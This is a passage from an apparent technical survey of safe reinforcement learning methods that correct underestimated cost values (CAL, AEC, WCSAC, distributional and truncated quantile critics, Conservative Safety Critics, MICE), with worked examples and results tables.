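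On the same tasks, they varied $c$ from 0 to 1,000. Without the quadratic penalty, cost and reward oscillated severely, and the agent did worse on both. Large values of $c$ gave smoother training but slower gains in reward. The right value depends on the task, and they used 10 for most tasks, 100 for the Ant, and 1,000 for the HalfCheetah and Humanoid.

In another comparison, the bound alone, even with a much larger $k$, led to more violations and larger swings than CAL with $k = 0.5$. The penalty therefore accounts for a good part of CAL's safety during training, so not all of its success is evidence about underestimation. The runs with $k = 0$ are better evidence because they keep the penalty and remove only the margin.

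The number of critics mattered less. Larger ensembles generally lowered cost, most visibly on CarButton2, the hardest of the three tasks tested, and much less on Hopper and PointButton2. This is partly because the standard deviation in the formula depends on the number of critics. With independent errors, it averages $0.56\sigma$ for two critics, $0.80\sigma$ for four and $0.87\sigma$ for six, so going from four to six raises the margin by only about 9%. CAL uses four critics for running tasks and six for navigation tasks. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varied the number of cost critics in a related algorithm on PointButton1, with four runs per setting. Eight critics did better than the algorithm's usual setup under the stricter of two risk limits and worse under the looser one, while five gave the most consistent results.

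Li and colleagues also compared CAL with a Lagrangian version of SAC in three simulated driving scenarios. The table gives the number of collisions and road departures during training, and the number of collisions in 2,000 test drives.

| Scenario | Training: SAC-Lagrangian | Training: CAL | Test: SAC-Lagrangian | Test: CAL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Overtaking | 1,570 | 1,544 | 194 | 186 |
| Intersection | 1,755 | 739 | 33 | 23 |
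| T-junction | 1,965 | 1,675 | 55 | 36 |

CAL was safer in every column, but by very different amounts. Each figure comes from a single training run, so only the large gap at the intersection is convincing on its own. Every method exceeded the near-zero cost limit throughout training, so these results show how much CAL reduces accidents but provide little evidence about whether it can stay within a limit.

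### Four weeks of advertising bids

Wu and colleagues also tried CAL on a real advertising platform. Advertisers bid for slots on web pages, and each sets a target return on investment (ROI), the revenue it wants per unit of spending. The platform's policy multiplies each bid by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5 to maximise the advertisers' total payments while giving each advertiser at least its target return.

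The policy could change only once a week. Between updates it generated 51.2 million bidding records, for a total of 204.8 million from 47,244 advertisers over the four weeks. An update based on an overly optimistic estimate therefore does damage for a whole week before anyone can correct it, so a cautious estimate suits this setting. Each advertiser switched among the policies during the evaluation so that differences between advertisers would not distort the comparison.

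Each cell shows payments in normalised units, then the percentage of ROI violations. CUP is an on-policy method that moves each improved policy back towards the limit.

| Method | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAL | 656.31 / 30.55% | 372.51 / 23.04% | 208.65 / 18.15% | 226.37 / 17.26% |
| CUP | 433.33 / 31.86% | 116.89 / 22.63% | 59.47 / 20.88% | 95.80 / 19.50% |
| CVPO | 374.38 / 31.66% | 92.23 / 23.44% | 25.20 / 21.38% | 51.06 / 20.52% |
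| SAC with PID | 367.82 / 32.30% | 105.12 / 25.77% | 29.71 / 23.12% | 58.22 / 23.07% |
| WCSAC | 270.23 / 30.43% | 96.38 / 25.51% | 0 / 22.57% | 25.61 / 22.70% |

CAL brought in the highest payments every week. Its violation rate was the lowest in weeks 3 and 4 and the second lowest in weeks 1 and 2. The researchers normalised the payments to protect company data, and the zero for WCSAC in week 3 suggests that they subtracted a baseline. If so, the normalised payments can be used to rank the methods, but not to calculate how many times more one brought in than another.

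The gains in safety were modest. In week 4, CAL's violation rate was 2.2 percentage points below that of the next best method, and CAL still missed the target in about one case in six. The trial also didn't include CAL with $k = 0$, so it can't show how much the cautious estimate contributed.

### Correcting in both directions

CAL's margin can only raise a cost estimate, which helps if the mean is too low. But Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Enhancing Off-Policy Constrained Reinforcement Learning through Adaptive Ensemble C Estimation* that the error can change sign as the multiplier changes. They trained SAC on the Hopper speed task with the multiplier fixed at 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1, using the smaller, the average or the larger of two cost estimates. The resulting estimates were too high in some settings and too low in others, and none of the three rules worked in every setting. This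 fits the earlier formula, in which the underestimation bias is zero when the multiplier is zero and grows as the multiplier increases.

Their method, Adaptive Ensemble C-learning (AEC), adjusts the correction during training. It sorts the estimates of $N$ cost critics and discards some of them before averaging. An integer $K$ sets how many and from which end:

- If $K$ is positive, the target uses the mean of the highest $N-K$ estimates.
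- If $K$ is negative, it uses the mean of the lowest $N-|K|$.

With five estimates of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, $K = 2$ gives $(3+4+5)/3 = 4$, $K = 0$ gives 3, and $K = -2$ gives 2. Zhang and colleagues proved that the expected bias rises with $K$ and, with enough critics, changes from negative to positive, so some value of $K$ should bring it close to zero. The proof assumes that the errors are uniformly distributed and that all actions are equally good.

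To choose $K$, AEC runs a test episode with the current policy, adds up the discounted costs that follow each step, and compares these sums with the critics' estimates. A PID controller then adjusts $K$ to counteract the average error. *Adaptive Ensemble Q-learning* (2023), a similar method for rewards, uses the measured error to change the number of critics instead.

Zhang and colleagues also changed the multiplier update. The limit applies to a whole episode, but the replay buffer consists mostly of states from the middle of episodes. They therefore store the first state of every episode separately and compare the limit with the cost estimates for those states only. This removes the mismatch between old routes and new ones, but any discounted estimate from the start of an episode gives little weight to late costs.

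They tested AEC on nine tasks with five seeds each. SAC with AEC ended with an average cost below the limit on all nine. The table compares it with whichever of five on-policy methods earned the most reward.

| Task (cost limit) | AEC with SAC: reward / cost | Best on-policy method: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|
| Walker (81.89) | 2,954 / 77.9 | 2,186 / 79.5 |
| Ant running in a circle (50) | 3,636 / 48.3 | 763 / 46.0 |
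| PointGoal1 (3) | 22.2 / 2.9 | 5.8 / 2.8 |
| CarGoal1 (3) | 7.4 / 1.3 | 3.5 / 2.4 |

Much of the difference in reward may come from SAC's reuse of old data, so the ablations are more informative about the correction itself. On the Walker and Swimmer tasks, replacing AEC with a plain average of the same number of critics made the learning curves fluctuate strongly. When the multiplier update went back to using the whole replay buffer, the agent stayed far below its limit on the Walker and went far over it on the Swimmer. Using 10, 15 or 20 critics made little difference on the Walker.

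AEC has an advantage over CAL because it measures the error instead of inferring it from disagreement. This requires extra test episodes, which would also cause accidents on a real robot. AEC still works only if the critics disagree, because if all five estimates are 1, every value of $K$ gives 1.

### When every critic agrees on zero

The main weakness of all these methods is that the critics can agree on a wrong estimate. The narrow route from the previous section has a small risk of a long stay in a hazard, and its true expected cost is 0.5. After 50 trips without an accident, however, all the critics estimate a cost close to zero. Their standard deviation is also close to zero, and so is the bound for any moderate $k$. Adding more critics does not help, because they all learn from the same 50 trips.

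The bound can even draw the agent towards such places. A well-known route with a mean cost estimate of 1.0 and a disagreement of 0.2 has a bound of 1.1 at $k = 0.5$. The narrow route has a bound of zero, so the agent prefers that route if the rewards are equal.

This may be why Wu and colleagues saw no early overestimation on PointButton2, where costs are sparse. Or the critics may have disagreed there, but by too little to push the bound above the true cost.

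Bootstrapping, which gives each critic a different random sample of the data, does not by itself create disagreement about accidents if the data contain none, because any sample from 50 accident-free trips is also accident-free. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make the general point that such sampling cannot produce uncertainty that is absent from the data. In comments that NeurIPS published with the paper, a reviewer doubted that zero is special here and suspected that data points all equal to 1 would cause the same false confidence. That seems right, but in constrained learning critics see zero most often, and it is also the most dangerous value to extrapolate.

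Osband and colleagues propose adding a fixed random network, called a prior, to each critic. Training adjusts only the rest of the critic, so that the sum fits the data. The trained part learns to cancel the prior where the robot has driven, so the critics agree there, but nothing forces it to do so in a corner the robot has never visited. If four priors contribute −2, −1, 1 and 2 in that corner, the standard deviation is about 1.6, and the bound at $k = 2$ is about 3.2 instead of zero.

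Adding priors restores the ensemble's uncertainty about unvisited places, but it helps much less on the narrow route, where 50 harmless trips train every critic to cancel its prior. An ensemble with priors would raise the cost estimate for the unknown corner but still miss the risk of a rare accident on a route the robot uses every day.

Li and colleagues suggest random priors as future work because their algorithm trains all its critics on a common target that mixes their estimates. The critics therefore learn from highly correlated signals, which may reduce their disagreement about unfamiliar situations. They also suggest replaying informative transitions more often, which would help critics learn from the first accident but cannot help before it.

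Recent work on diverse ensembles has mostly had other aims. *UACER* (2025) gives each critic its own starting weights and adds noise to its parameters, to make agents robust against an adversary. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) adds noise to the training of its reward critics so that they explore different solutions. *BCPPO* (2026) comes closer, with cost critics that start from different weights and learn from different random parts of the data. It penalises actions on which these critics disagree, and handles the average cost with a PID multiplier and the usual cost advantage. According to the paper, disagreement does not prove that an action is unsafe, because it can result from unstable training as well as from missing data. *BCPPO* also sets a minimum of 0.000001 for the standard deviation, which prevents numerical errors if all the critics converge but is far too small to make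 the agent cautious.

Measured costs can expose an error that every critic shares. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) compares the critic's average estimate with the average discounted cost of recent episodes, and corrects each estimate by the difference when searching for safer actions to guide the actor. If the critic averages 1.5 and the episodes averaged 3.0, an action with an estimate of 1.2 counts as 2.7, above the limit of 2.5. Liu and colleagues call this a heuristic, because the two averages cover different states. The correction also shifts every estimate by the same amount, so the narrow route still looks safer than the well-known one. It reflects the danger of the narrow route only after the robot has had an accident there.

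## Estimating the costly tail and training critics to be pessimistic

Besides using disagreement between critics, an agent can raise its cost estimates by basing them on the costliest outcomes instead of the average, discarding the lowest predictions, or training its critic to overestimate danger.

### Constraining the worst episodes

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, introduced Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, which limits the CVaR of an episode's cost. If $C$ is the discounted cost from a state and action onwards, and $F_C^{-1}(1-\alpha)$ is the level that only a fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes exceed, then

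$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\,C \mid C \ge F_C^{-1}(1-\alpha)\,\big].$$

The designer chooses the risk level $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and at $\alpha = 0.1$ it is the average of the costliest tenth of outcomes.

Suppose ten episodes under one policy have discounted costs of 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 6. Their mean is 2.0, which is within the limit of 2.5. The costliest half averages 3.0, and the costliest tenth is the single episode with a cost of 6. The policy therefore meets the limit if it applies to the mean, but breaks it if it applies to the average of the costliest half ($\alpha = 0.5$) or tenth ($\alpha = 0.1$).

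An agent can't run hundreds of episodes from every state to find the costliest ones, so WCSAC learns the spread of costs. One network estimates the mean $Q_C$ and another estimates the variance $V_C$, which also obeys a bootstrapping equation:

$$V_C(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[c^2 + 2\gamma c\,Q_C(s',a') + \gamma^2\big(V_C(s',a') + Q_C(s',a')^2\big)\big] - Q_C(s,a)^2.$$

The algorithm then assumes that costs follow a bell curve, for which CVaR has a simple formula:

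$$\Gamma_\alpha(s,a) = Q_C(s,a) + \frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\sqrt{V_C(s,a)}.$$

Here $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution functions of the standard normal distribution. The fraction is 0.20 at $\alpha = 0.9$, 0.80 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 1.75 at $\alpha = 0.1$. The algorithm is otherwise SAC with a Lagrange multiplier, with $\Gamma_\alpha$ replacing $Q_C$ in both the actor's objective and the multiplier update.

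Yang and colleagues tested it on a navigation task with a fixed hazard and a limit of 15 unsafe steps per episode. They trained each agent three times and ran 100 test episodes per run.

| Agent | Mean cost | Worst tenth | Reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

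Almost all of SAC-Lagrangian's cost came from its worst episodes. The worst tenth had an average cost of 141.8, which contributed 14.2 to the overall average, so the other nine-tenths had an average cost of about 0.1. Only WCSAC with $\alpha = 0.1$ kept the average cost of its worst tenth within 15, and it earned the least reward of the four agents. Agents with lower risk levels also had fewer violations during training.

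The worst tenth is just thirty episodes, which could all come from one bad training run. The result at $\alpha = 0.9$ also calls for caution, because that setting adds only a fifth of a standard deviation to the mean, which seems too little to explain a drop in mean cost from 14.3 to 4.2.

### Randomness is not the same as estimation error

WCSAC protects against aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that remains however much the agent learns. Its safety margin, unlike CAL's, therefore doesn't shrink with more data. Even with a perfect critic, the CVaR would be above the mean cost whenever episodes differ in cost.

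The extra caution can compensate for a low estimate by accident. Suppose the critic underestimates the mean cost by 0.8, costs have a standard deviation of 1.5, and $\alpha = 0.5$, which gives a margin of 0.8 standard deviations, or $0.8 \times 1.5 = 1.2$. Training settles where the estimated mean plus this margin equals the limit of 2.5, so the estimated mean is 1.3 and the true mean is 2.1, still below the limit. On a task with a standard deviation of 0.2, the margin is only 0.16, which is too small to cover the error. The true mean then settles at 3.14, or about 31 unsafe steps per episode against a limit of 25.

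The variance estimate can also be too low for the same reasons as the mean. Where the robot has never had an accident, both estimates can be zero, which makes $\Gamma_\alpha$ zero at any risk level. Yang and colleagues train two reward critics and use the lower estimate, but they train only one network for the mean cost, so nothing in WCSAC directly corrects that estimate.

### Learning the whole distribution

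The bell curve itself introduces error. For the ten episodes above, the standard deviation is 1.48, so the formula gives 4.6 for the worst tenth, but the true figure is 6. *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) replaces the curve with a network that can learn a distribution of any shape. The network takes a fraction such as 0.9 as an extra input and outputs the matching quantile, the cost that 90% of outcomes stay below. To estimate CVaR, the agent averages the outputs for random fractions between $1-\alpha$ and 1.

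The network learns each quantile by minimizing a lopsided penalty. For the 0.9 quantile, an estimate that is too low incurs nine times the penalty of one that is too high by the same amount, so the estimate settles at a value that only a tenth of the targets exceed. The researchers smooth this penalty to make training easier, which they note can bias the learned distribution.

They first compared the two versions on a toy game in which a spy collects information on a series of missions and leaves traces, which count as cost. In one variant, the total cost roughly follows a bell curve, and both versions met their limits. In the other, spies who learn too little retire after five missions, so total costs form two clusters. The Gaussian version exceeded its limit in this variant at low risk levels, while the quantile version met its limit at every level tested.

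The result for robot navigation was more surprising. The table shows each agent's mean cost, its mean cost in the worst half of episodes, and its reward. Each agent was trained ten times with a cost limit of 25.

| Cost critic | $\alpha$ | PointGoal1: mean / worst half / reward | CarButton1: mean / worst half / reward |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.0 | 40.4 / 61.2 / 23.1 | 65.0 / 80.9 / 11.5 |
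| Gaussian | 0.5 | 37.2 / 38.3 / 19.5 | 58.5 / 63.0 / 7.1 |
| Quantile | 1.0 | 23.4 / 28.7 / 15.5 | 24.0 / 32.3 / 1.4 |
| Quantile | 0.5 | 20.8 / 22.6 / 9.2 | 16.0 / 20.1 / 0.6 |

At $\alpha = 1$, both versions limit only the mean, so the shape of the bell curve has no effect. The Gaussian agent still exceeded its limit by 15 unsafe steps on PointGoal1 and by 40 on CarButton1. Its multiplier had quickly settled at a small value, and Yang and colleagues suspect that the critic's estimate was below the limit while the true cost was above it. One would expect this failure when the multiplier is updated using a critic that underestimates cost, though old replay data and discounting could also contribute.

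Being more cautious about the tail did little to fix it. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.5 reduced the Gaussian agent's mean cost by only 3 steps on PointGoal1 and 7 on CarButton1, while switching to the quantile critic at $\alpha = 1$ reduced it by 17 and 41. The improvement therefore seems to come mainly from learning the mean better rather than from risk aversion. The researchers hypothesize that quantile learning improves exploration and prevents overfitting, but they did not measure the bias. On CarButton1, the quantile agents also gave up nearly all of the 21.4 reward that unconstrained SAC earned in exchange for safety.

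A CVaR limit is reliable only if the tail of the cost distribution is estimated accurately. Kim et al. (2023), in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, tried to reduce bias in that estimate by training the critic on targets that combine several steps of recorded costs with its own predictions. Their algorithm had 1.78 times fewer violations than the baselines on tasks with a single constraint. That figure is for the whole algorithm, so it doesn't show how much the new targets helped.

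Caution about the tail can also stop an agent from reaching its goal. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* reports this for WCSAC in a small maze. Yang and colleagues state that their method cannot ensure safe training, because the agent has to experience costly episodes before it can learn how costly they are.

### Dropping the lowest quantiles

Li and colleagues adapted truncated quantile critics, a method others had developed for rewards, to estimate costs. Each critic predicts a list of quantiles. The algorithm pools and sorts the quantiles from all the critics, removes some from one end and uses the rest as bootstrapping targets. The original method removes the highest values to counter overestimation of rewards, whereas Li and colleagues remove the lowest cost values.

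Suppose two cost critics each predict five quantiles for the next state:

- Critic A: 0, 0, 1, 2, 4 (mean 1.4)
- Critic B: 0, 1, 1, 3, 6 (mean 2.2)
- Pooled and sorted: 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 (mean 1.8)

Removing the lowest two values raises the mean to 2.25, and removing the lowest four raises it to 2.83, above the limit of 2.5. Each remaining value $z$ becomes a target $c + \gamma z$ for both critics. If the values were rewards, removing the highest two would lower the mean to 1.0.

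The size of the increase depends on how spread out the pooled list is. Truncation treats spread the same way whether it comes from random outcomes or from disagreement among the critics. As with AEC, removing values changes nothing if they are all equal. The increase also enters the bootstrapping target, so it builds up along the robot's path.

On running tasks, Li and colleagues used five critics with 25 quantiles each and set the number of dropped values to 2 for reward and 5 for cost. They turned truncation off for navigation, where goals and accidents are rare, because dropping too many values can suppress learning. For example, suppose nine of ten pooled reward quantiles are 0 and the tenth, for reaching the goal, is 10. Removing the highest value leaves a mean of 0, so the robot has no incentive to look for the goal.

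Costs have the opposite problem. If nine cost quantiles are 0 and the tenth is 10, the estimated risk of an accident is 10%. Removing one zero raises the estimate to 11%. If every update removes the lowest tenth, the estimate ten steps earlier is 29%, although the true risk is still 10%. The robot may then avoid a large area around each hazard.

For navigation, Li and colleagues therefore pooled all the quantiles and used a cautious CVaR estimate, based on roughly the worst half of outcomes, for both the actor and the multiplier. This did not prevent the early underestimation described above, because an agent with no accidents in its data has no high quantiles to average.

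The evidence for truncating costs comes only from the running tasks, because in the driving tests the researchers dropped one reward quantile and no cost quantiles. Test costs on the running tasks ended well below the limit, and the researchers credit this partly to truncation. Their ablations changed the exploration rule but kept the quantile critics, so how much truncation itself contributed is unknown.

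### Training a critic to overestimate danger

In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2021) build caution into the critic's training. They consider failures that end an episode, such as a robot falling over. Each failure has a cost of 1, so the expected cost of an episode is its probability of failure. The limit $\chi$ is the highest failure probability the designer accepts.

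Their critic minimises

$$w\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[Q_C(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q_C(s,a)\big]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[(Q_C(s,a)-y)^2\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the replay buffer, $y$ is the usual bootstrapping target and $w$ sets the strength of the added term. The last part is ordinary critic training. The part in large brackets pushes estimates down for recorded actions and up for actions that the current policy would choose. It comes from conservative Q-learning, a method for learning from fixed datasets that lowers reward estimates, with the sign reversed.

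For a critic that stores a separate value for each state and action, setting the derivative to zero shows how far each estimate moves:

$$\hat Q_C(s,a) = y + w\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{p_{\mathcal{D}}(a\mid s)} - 1\right).$$

Here $p_{\mathcal{D}}(a\mid s)$ is the share of recorded actions in state $s$ that were $a$. Suppose the policy turns left 60% of the time, but only 20% of the recorded actions are left turns, and the target is a 5% risk for both directions. With $w = 0.05$, the estimated risk of turning left rises by 10 percentage points to 15%, and the estimated risk of turning right falls by 2.5 points to 2.5%, half the target.

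The estimate rises by 0.05 on average over the actions the policy chooses. This average change is never negative, and it is zero only if the policy matches the data. The method is therefore cautious about actions that the agent has begun to favour but has rarely tried. Unlike an ensemble, it doesn't rely on disagreement among several critics.

### Filtering actions before the robot moves

The agent also uses this critic to screen its actions. It executes an action only if the estimated failure probability is at most

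$$\kappa = (1-\gamma)\big(\chi - \hat J_{\text{prev}}\big),$$

where $\hat J_{\text{prev}}$ is the share of episodes that ended in failure in the previous batch. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a limit of 3% and a previous failure rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.0002, or 2 in 10,000. If the previous failure rate was 3% or more, the threshold is zero or negative, and no action with a positive estimated risk can pass.

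In practice, the agent draws up to 100 candidate actions from its policy and takes the one with the lowest estimate, even if none passes. The limit is necessary because, as Bharadhwaj and colleagues point out, a critic that overestimates too much would reject every action and the robot would never move.

The filter reintroduces the bias that comes from picking the lowest of several noisy estimates. With 100 equally risky actions and independent errors, the chosen estimate would be about $2.5\sigma$ too low on average. The bias is smaller for similar candidates, but the added training term still has to outweigh it.

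*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* criticises methods that resample or block actions for relying on strict assumptions, such as a known environment or an existing safe policy, and for exploring too cautiously. The first criticism doesn't apply well to Conservative Safety Critics, which require only a signal when the agent fails. The second has some support, because reward grew more slowly under a stricter limit in the original experiments.

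### What the safety bound assumes

The policy update resembles CPO's, with a trust region of size $\varphi$, but it uses the raised cost estimates and a Lagrange multiplier. Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the new policy's chance of failure satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le \chi + \zeta - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\sqrt{2\varphi}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

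This is CPO's bound, with the same $\varepsilon$ and two new terms. The error in the measured failure rate, $\zeta$, shrinks with more data. The average overestimation of the cost advantage, $\Delta$, tightens the bound. The proof assumes that:

- every executed action passes the filter;
- each update solves the constrained problem exactly;
- the critic really does overestimate the cost advantage on average.

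With the paper's settings, the last term is again about $1{,}400\,\varepsilon$. The researchers can give only $\varepsilon \le 2$ as a general limit, which makes the term 2,800, far above the maximum probability of 1. To cancel the last term, $\Delta$ must be at least $14\,\varepsilon$, or 28 in this worst case. But the critic's estimates are capped at 1, so $\Delta$ can't be more than 2. An overestimate of 0.1 would be enough only if $\varepsilon$ were below about 0.007.

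The assumption about the filter also fails early in training, when the agent often runs out of attempts to find an action below the threshold and takes one above it. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the limit held for most of training in their experiments. Those results are evidence about the tasks they tested, and the bound adds little further support.

### Failures during training

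The experiments covered five simulated tasks, with four training runs each. A point robot and a car crossed mazes with traps, and the point robot was counted as failing after it had spent 25 steps in traps. A robot arm had to push a block without toppling it in one task, and without letting it leave a marked area in another. A four-legged robot learned to walk, starting from a controller that could already make it stand.

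Conservative Safety Critics reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, and earned similar or higher reward. CPO and an ensemble of 20 safety critics also eventually reached failure rates near zero, but much later. With Conservative Safety Critics, the rate typically fell below the limit after about 500 episodes. Before that there were quite a few failures, even with $\chi = 0$, which the researchers attribute mainly to the critic's errors early in training.

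It is less clear how much of this comes from the added training term. Performance was nearly the same with $w$ set to 0.05, 0.5 and 5, although by the formula above, a hundredfold increase in $w$ should change the estimates greatly, at least until they reach the cap. The filter may therefore account for much of the benefit. The best evidence for the training term is the comparison with the ensemble agent, which also had a safety critic but trained it differently.

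In a further test, the researchers gave each agent 1,000 recorded steps from the car maze, labelled by whether the car was in a trap. Every method then failed less often, and theirs improved the most. A few examples of known dangers can evidently replace some of the accidents the agent would otherwise need to learn from.

### What each method can miss

| Method | Raises the estimate when | Must have seen | Caution set by |
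|---|---|---|---|
| WCSAC | costs vary between episodes | costly episodes | risk level $\alpha$ (lower is more cautious) |
| Truncated quantile critics | costs vary or critics disagree | varied costs, unless the critics disagree | number of low quantiles dropped |
| Conservative Safety Critics | the policy favours actions that are rare in the data | failures | weight $w$ and failure limit $\chi$ |

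WCSAC can't learn the tail of the cost distribution in a corner the robot has never visited, because it has no cost data from there. Truncation helps only if the critics happen to predict a wide range of costs there. The training term in Conservative Safety Critics applies only to recorded states, so it doesn't raise estimates inside the corner. It can still raise the estimate for turning into the corner if the robot has passed the entrance but rarely turned in.

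Before the first accident, all three methods fail on the narrow route from earlier, which has a 1% risk of 50 unsafe steps. After fifty harmless trips, the mean and tail costs are both zero, and the robot has taken the route so often that its actions no longer count as rare. If the next trip has an accident, the average cost over the 51 trips is about 1, ignoring discounting. Dropping the lowest fifth of outcomes raises that to 1.2, and the training term adds almost nothing. The worst tenth of trips averages about 10, so an agent that limits CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ reacts to the accident ten times as strongly as one that limits the mean.

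## Adding a remembered-danger penalty to the cost

After an accident on the narrow route, an agent could store the states in which it happened and treat similar states as costly. Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), which Gao and colleagues propose to counter underestimation, works this way. They call the added cost intrinsic because the agent computes it from its own memory, and they call the environment's cost extrinsic.

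### Dangers that a network forgets

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) had already used stored dangers to address a related problem, in which a neural network forgets dangers it has learned. An agent that has learned to avoid a cliff stops collecting data there. New experience pushes the old falls out of the replay buffer while training keeps changing the network's weights, so its estimates near the cliff drift until approaching the cliff has a high estimated value again. With a buffer of a million steps and 1,000-step episodes, a fall leaves the buffer after 1,000 episodes. Danger estimates can therefore become too low even when the algorithm doesn't take a minimum over noisy values.

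In the toy game Adventure Seeker, a player earns more reward higher up a hill but falls off if it goes too far. A deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network, quickly learned to stop short of the edge. With further training, it began moving uphill from every position, and the player fell again.

Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that predicts the probability of a catastrophe within the next few steps. After each catastrophe, the agent stores the last few states before it in a danger buffer and the episode's earlier states in a safe buffer. The fear network is trained on equal numbers of states from each buffer, so it keeps seeing dangerous states even when catastrophes become rare. The agent then multiplies the predicted probability by a fixed fear factor and subtracts the result from the Q-learning target.

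All the agents with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs of Adventure Seeker. Replaying catastrophes more often, without a fear network, did not improve on the standard DQN. Intrinsic fear also required labelling enough of the steps before a catastrophe as dangerous. In a pole-balancing task, Lipton and colleagues first labelled only a few, and on the bad runs the network predicted danger five moves before the pole fell, too late to save it. They then labelled twenty steps as dangerous.

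On the Atari game Asteroids, intrinsic fear led to more reward and fewer lost lives. On Seaquest, it raised reward but left the rate of lost lives about the same. The main theorem about intrinsic fear is consistent with this result, because it limits the lost reward but not the number of catastrophes. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in danger states at most 1% of the time, a fear factor of 0.5 lowers the average reward by at most 0.005.

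### How MICE turns stored states into a cost

MICE applies the idea to constrained learning and replaces the fear network with a direct comparison of states:

1. The robot drives a batch of episodes, and the agent stores every state with a positive extrinsic cost. The memory holds only states from the latest policy that gathered data.
2. A fixed random matrix compresses each stored state into a shorter list of numbers.
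3. The agent compresses each state it is evaluating in the same way and finds the ten nearest stored states.
4. It converts the ten distances into similarities, adds them up and takes the square root.

Multiplying states by a matrix of random Gaussian numbers compresses them while roughly preserving the distances between them, a result known as the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. The compression saves time because the agent compares every state with the whole memory. A robot that spends 60 steps per episode in hazards stores 1,800 states in 30 episodes, and comparing them with 30,000 new states takes 54 million distance calculations. When Gao and colleagues removed the compression, training took much longer, with no benefit to reward or safety.

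With $f$ for the compression and $s_1^m,\dots,s_k^m$ for the nearest stored states, the intrinsic cost is

$$c^I(s) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{k} K\big(f(s), f(s_i^m)\big)}, \qquad K = \frac{\xi}{l^2+\xi},$$

where $l$ is the distance between the two compressed states and $\xi = 0.001$. The last column of the table assumes that all ten neighbours are at the same distance.

| Distance $l$ | Similarity $K$ | Intrinsic cost |
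|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.16 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 3.02 |
| 0.03 | 0.53 | 2.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.10 |

The sum of similarities is a rough count of how often the robot has been in trouble in states like this one. Exploration methods use such counts to reward agents for visiting new states, whereas MICE uses them to penalise a return to old dangers. The square root makes the penalty fade more slowly than the similarity: between distances of 0.01 and 1, similarity falls by a factor of about 900 and the penalty by a factor of 30. MICE then normalises the penalty to keep training stable, so only the relative sizes in the table still apply.

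### How the penalty reaches the policy

The critic learns from a target that includes the intrinsic cost with a weight $\beta$:

$$y = c + \beta c^I(s) + \gamma\, Q_C(s',a').$$

The cost value estimate therefore rises near a remembered hazard, even on steps with no extrinsic cost. The increase accumulates through bootstrapping, as do the underestimates it is meant to offset. If $\beta c^I$ is 0.1 on each of the next ten steps, the cost value rises by 0.96, the equivalent of about ten unsafe steps per episode.

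The penalty also enters the constraint on each policy update. With $A_C$ for the ordinary cost advantage, CPO's condition becomes

$$J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_k,\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_C(s,a) + \beta c^I(s)\big] \le d,$$

and the trust region stays in place. It keeps the new policy close to the one that filled the memory, so that the stored dangers remain relevant. Gao and colleagues built one version of MICE on CPO and another on the PID Lagrangian method.

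In this condition, $c^I$ depends only on the state, and the states come from the old policy. The added term is therefore the same whatever actions the new policy chooses, so it tightens the limit but cannot make one action look safer than another. Only the critic can do that, by assigning a higher cost value to next states near remembered dangers. In the earlier example, a critic that was 2 too low near a hazard made driving towards it appear to reduce the cost by 0.48. If the memory raises the estimate near the hazard by 1, driving towards it appears to increase the cost by 0.51, so the robot prefers the safe action even though the estimate is still too low.

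### Adjusting the weight

A permanent penalty would leave the critic too high once the underestimation had gone, so MICE adjusts $\beta$ after each update of the critic:

$$\beta_{n+1} = \max\Big\{0,\; \gamma^n\Big(\beta_n - \frac{\alpha\,\epsilon_n}{c^I}\Big)\Big\}, \qquad \epsilon_n = Q_n - Q^*.$$

Here $n$ counts updates, $\alpha$ is the critic's step size, and $\epsilon_n$ is the error in its estimate $Q_n$. The true value $Q^*$ is unknown, so the agent instead uses the sum of discounted costs along trajectories from the current policy.

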